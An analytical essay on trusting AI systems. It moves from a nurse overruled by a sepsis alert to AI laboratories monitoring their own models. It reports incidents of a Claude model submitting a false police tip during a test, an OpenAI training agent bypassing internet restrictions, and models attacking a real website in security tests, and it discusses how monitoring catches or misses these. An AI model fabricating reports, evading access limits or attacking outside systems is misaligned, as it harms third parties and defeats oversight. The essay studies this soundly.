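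*When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You* (Bannon, Wall Street Journal, 2023) describes a sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received for a patient with leukaemia. She was sure the alert was wrong, because leukaemia can produce the same abnormal blood counts as sepsis. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she turned out to be mistaken. She did not override it, and drew the patient's blood as the protocol required.

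Beebe's action would look like deference in the hospital's records, although she had assessed the patient and disagreed with the alert before obeying it. She would be in trouble only if she overrode a correct alert. The patient bore the consequences of obeying a false one, which were an extra needle and a bigger bill.

There is a case for such rules, because sepsis can kill within hours and an unnecessary blood test usually does little harm. But the alerts can be inaccurate. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model on more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised an alert in 18 percent of them, but only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis, or about seven false alarms for each real case. It also missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. A nurse who expected that model's alerts to be wrong would usually have been right, but a hospital could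 still reasonably have asked her to check every patient it flagged. Such a protocol becomes a problem when it also prescribes the treatment.

Both stories rest largely on what the nurses told reporters. Neither includes figures on how many of the hospital's alerts were correct or how often nurses wrongly overrode one.

### AI laboratories and their own models

AI laboratories warn that their models may deceive people or slip out of control, and they use those models for much of their work. According to 404 Media, Anthropic says AI generates 90 percent of the code on most of its teams, and Google says AI generated three quarters of its new code in April.

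The programmer distrusts the agent because she expects frequent ordinary errors, whereas a laboratory may expect excellent code nearly all the time and worry about a rare, dangerous action that nobody asked for. Reading the code for bugs is a weak defence against such an action, since the agent may take it while working and leave no trace in the finished file. Laboratories therefore rely heavily on monitoring, and the time it took is on record for two cases from 2026.

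**Anthropic's false tip.** On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was running in an automated test that had it invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form and stated that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's report of October 9, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

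Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective had spent time on it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

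**OpenAI's pause.** On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, and abandoned the agent's training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that the pause covered use of those models with tools.

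Anthropic had the harder monitoring task, so the gap between its 81 days and OpenAI's 18 minutes does not by itself show that OpenAI was far more watchful. OpenAI's agent broke a limit that the company had set in advance, which software can detect. Anthropic's model did something its instructions allowed, so to object, a monitor would have had to recognise that the tip was false and that a police form was the wrong place for an experiment. The programmer whose agent makes a permitted change to a rounding rule faces the same difficulty.

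Anthropic has also searched its past records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that several Anthropic models reached the open internet during security tests because an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly. The models had been told they were in a simulation. One attacked a real company's website in four runs. According to Qianlong, two of the affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

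Reading those 481 million transcripts at a minute each would have taken people about 4,000 working years. Checking at this scale has to be mostly automatic, so a laboratory that distrusts its models ends up relying on software to watch them, and that software also needs checking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that security tests are especially likely to produce such incidents, because they reward persistence in getting round obstacles and are run many thousands of times.

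### Pausing under competition

Both companies tightened their rules during the autumn. Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that uses trial and reward. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October the company cut off internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

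On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

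The 14-day wait is a rare example of an organisation postponing its own reliance on a tool to allow time for checking. How much it helps depends on how fast problems come to light. With monitoring like OpenAI's in September, two weeks is ample. But a fault that took as long to surface as the false tip did would appear more than two months after the wait ended.

The delay to training probably does little to slow Anthropic in the race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. A precaution with so little effect on the race can still be a good one, but it is weak evidence of how a company would act if safety meant losing the lead. OpenAI's decision to shelve its model GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence, because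 the company gave up a product launch for a time. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which was due for release in October, after it fell short in alignment tests.

Critics think the laboratories are racing anyway. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement in which it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while trying to build it first. The organisers also point to the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week. A departing employee who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports criticised that company in similar terms, and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

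Anthropic has long defended its position by arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. The two billing firms could have reasoned the same way. Anthropic may be sincere and correct, but a company that simply wanted to win would say the same thing. The racing model described earlier predicts that companies will cut corners in either case.

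If rivals agreed to stop, a laboratory that felt trapped by competition would welcome a binding and verifiable pause, while one that wanted to win would look for reasons to refuse. No such pause has been offered, so the laboratories' motives remain untested. The published accounts also don't describe what the laboratories' own programmers do when an agent hands them nine files late in the day. The warnings come from executives and safety teams, but people across the companies produce the code, and many of the engineers may have no particular distrust of the agent they use.

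### How stories get published

News outlets are more likely to report a false murder tip than a programmer who reads her agent's changes and finds two mistakes, so published cases can make carelessness look more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 teams work under a usage quota, and 900 of them check their agents' work sensibly while 100 pass on nonsense. If articles cover one in ten of the careless teams and one in 300 of the sensible ones, readers will see ten stories of carelessness and three of care. Judging from those stories, they would think 77 percent of the teams were careless, when only 10 percent are.

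Reporters' methods also limit what these accounts can show. 404 Media's article includes an appeal for developers "being pressured to use AI" to get in touch. This is a reasonable way to find people who fear for their jobs, but it will seldom bring in someone who likes the company's agent and checks it well. The sources have good reason to be anonymous, but outsiders therefore cannot compare their accounts with a manager's or with the logs.

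Company accounts, by contrast, favor successes. Amazon chose to talk about Velocity Labs, but there is no article about any team that spent the same week undoing an agent's work. Combining success stories with failure stories does not produce a balanced sample, because both leave out ordinary cases.

Incident reports from laboratories have a further bias, since a company can disclose only what it has found. Suppose two laboratories' models each misbehave 20 times in a year, and the laboratory with good monitoring finds 15 of the incidents while the other finds three. If both publish everything they find, the careful laboratory looks five times as dangerous. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts led to several alarming news stories that a company would have avoided by never searching. The risk of public embarrassment can therefore discourage companies from doing the checks that a distrustful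 public would want.

The selection of cases matters less for conclusions about what can happen. One genuine account is enough to show that a worker can catch something an agent made up and still record the job as a success for AI, or that a nurse can correctly judge an alert to be wrong and still have to obey it. An employer can look for both in its own records.

Amazon may have accidentally created a better source of cases. If engineers accept Terkowitz's invitation to document where AI does not help them, the company will collect cases from people who never went to a reporter. Each case would include the task, the engineer's reason for distrust and some account of what the tool got wrong. The cases would still come only from engineers who believe that reporting a problem will not count against them.
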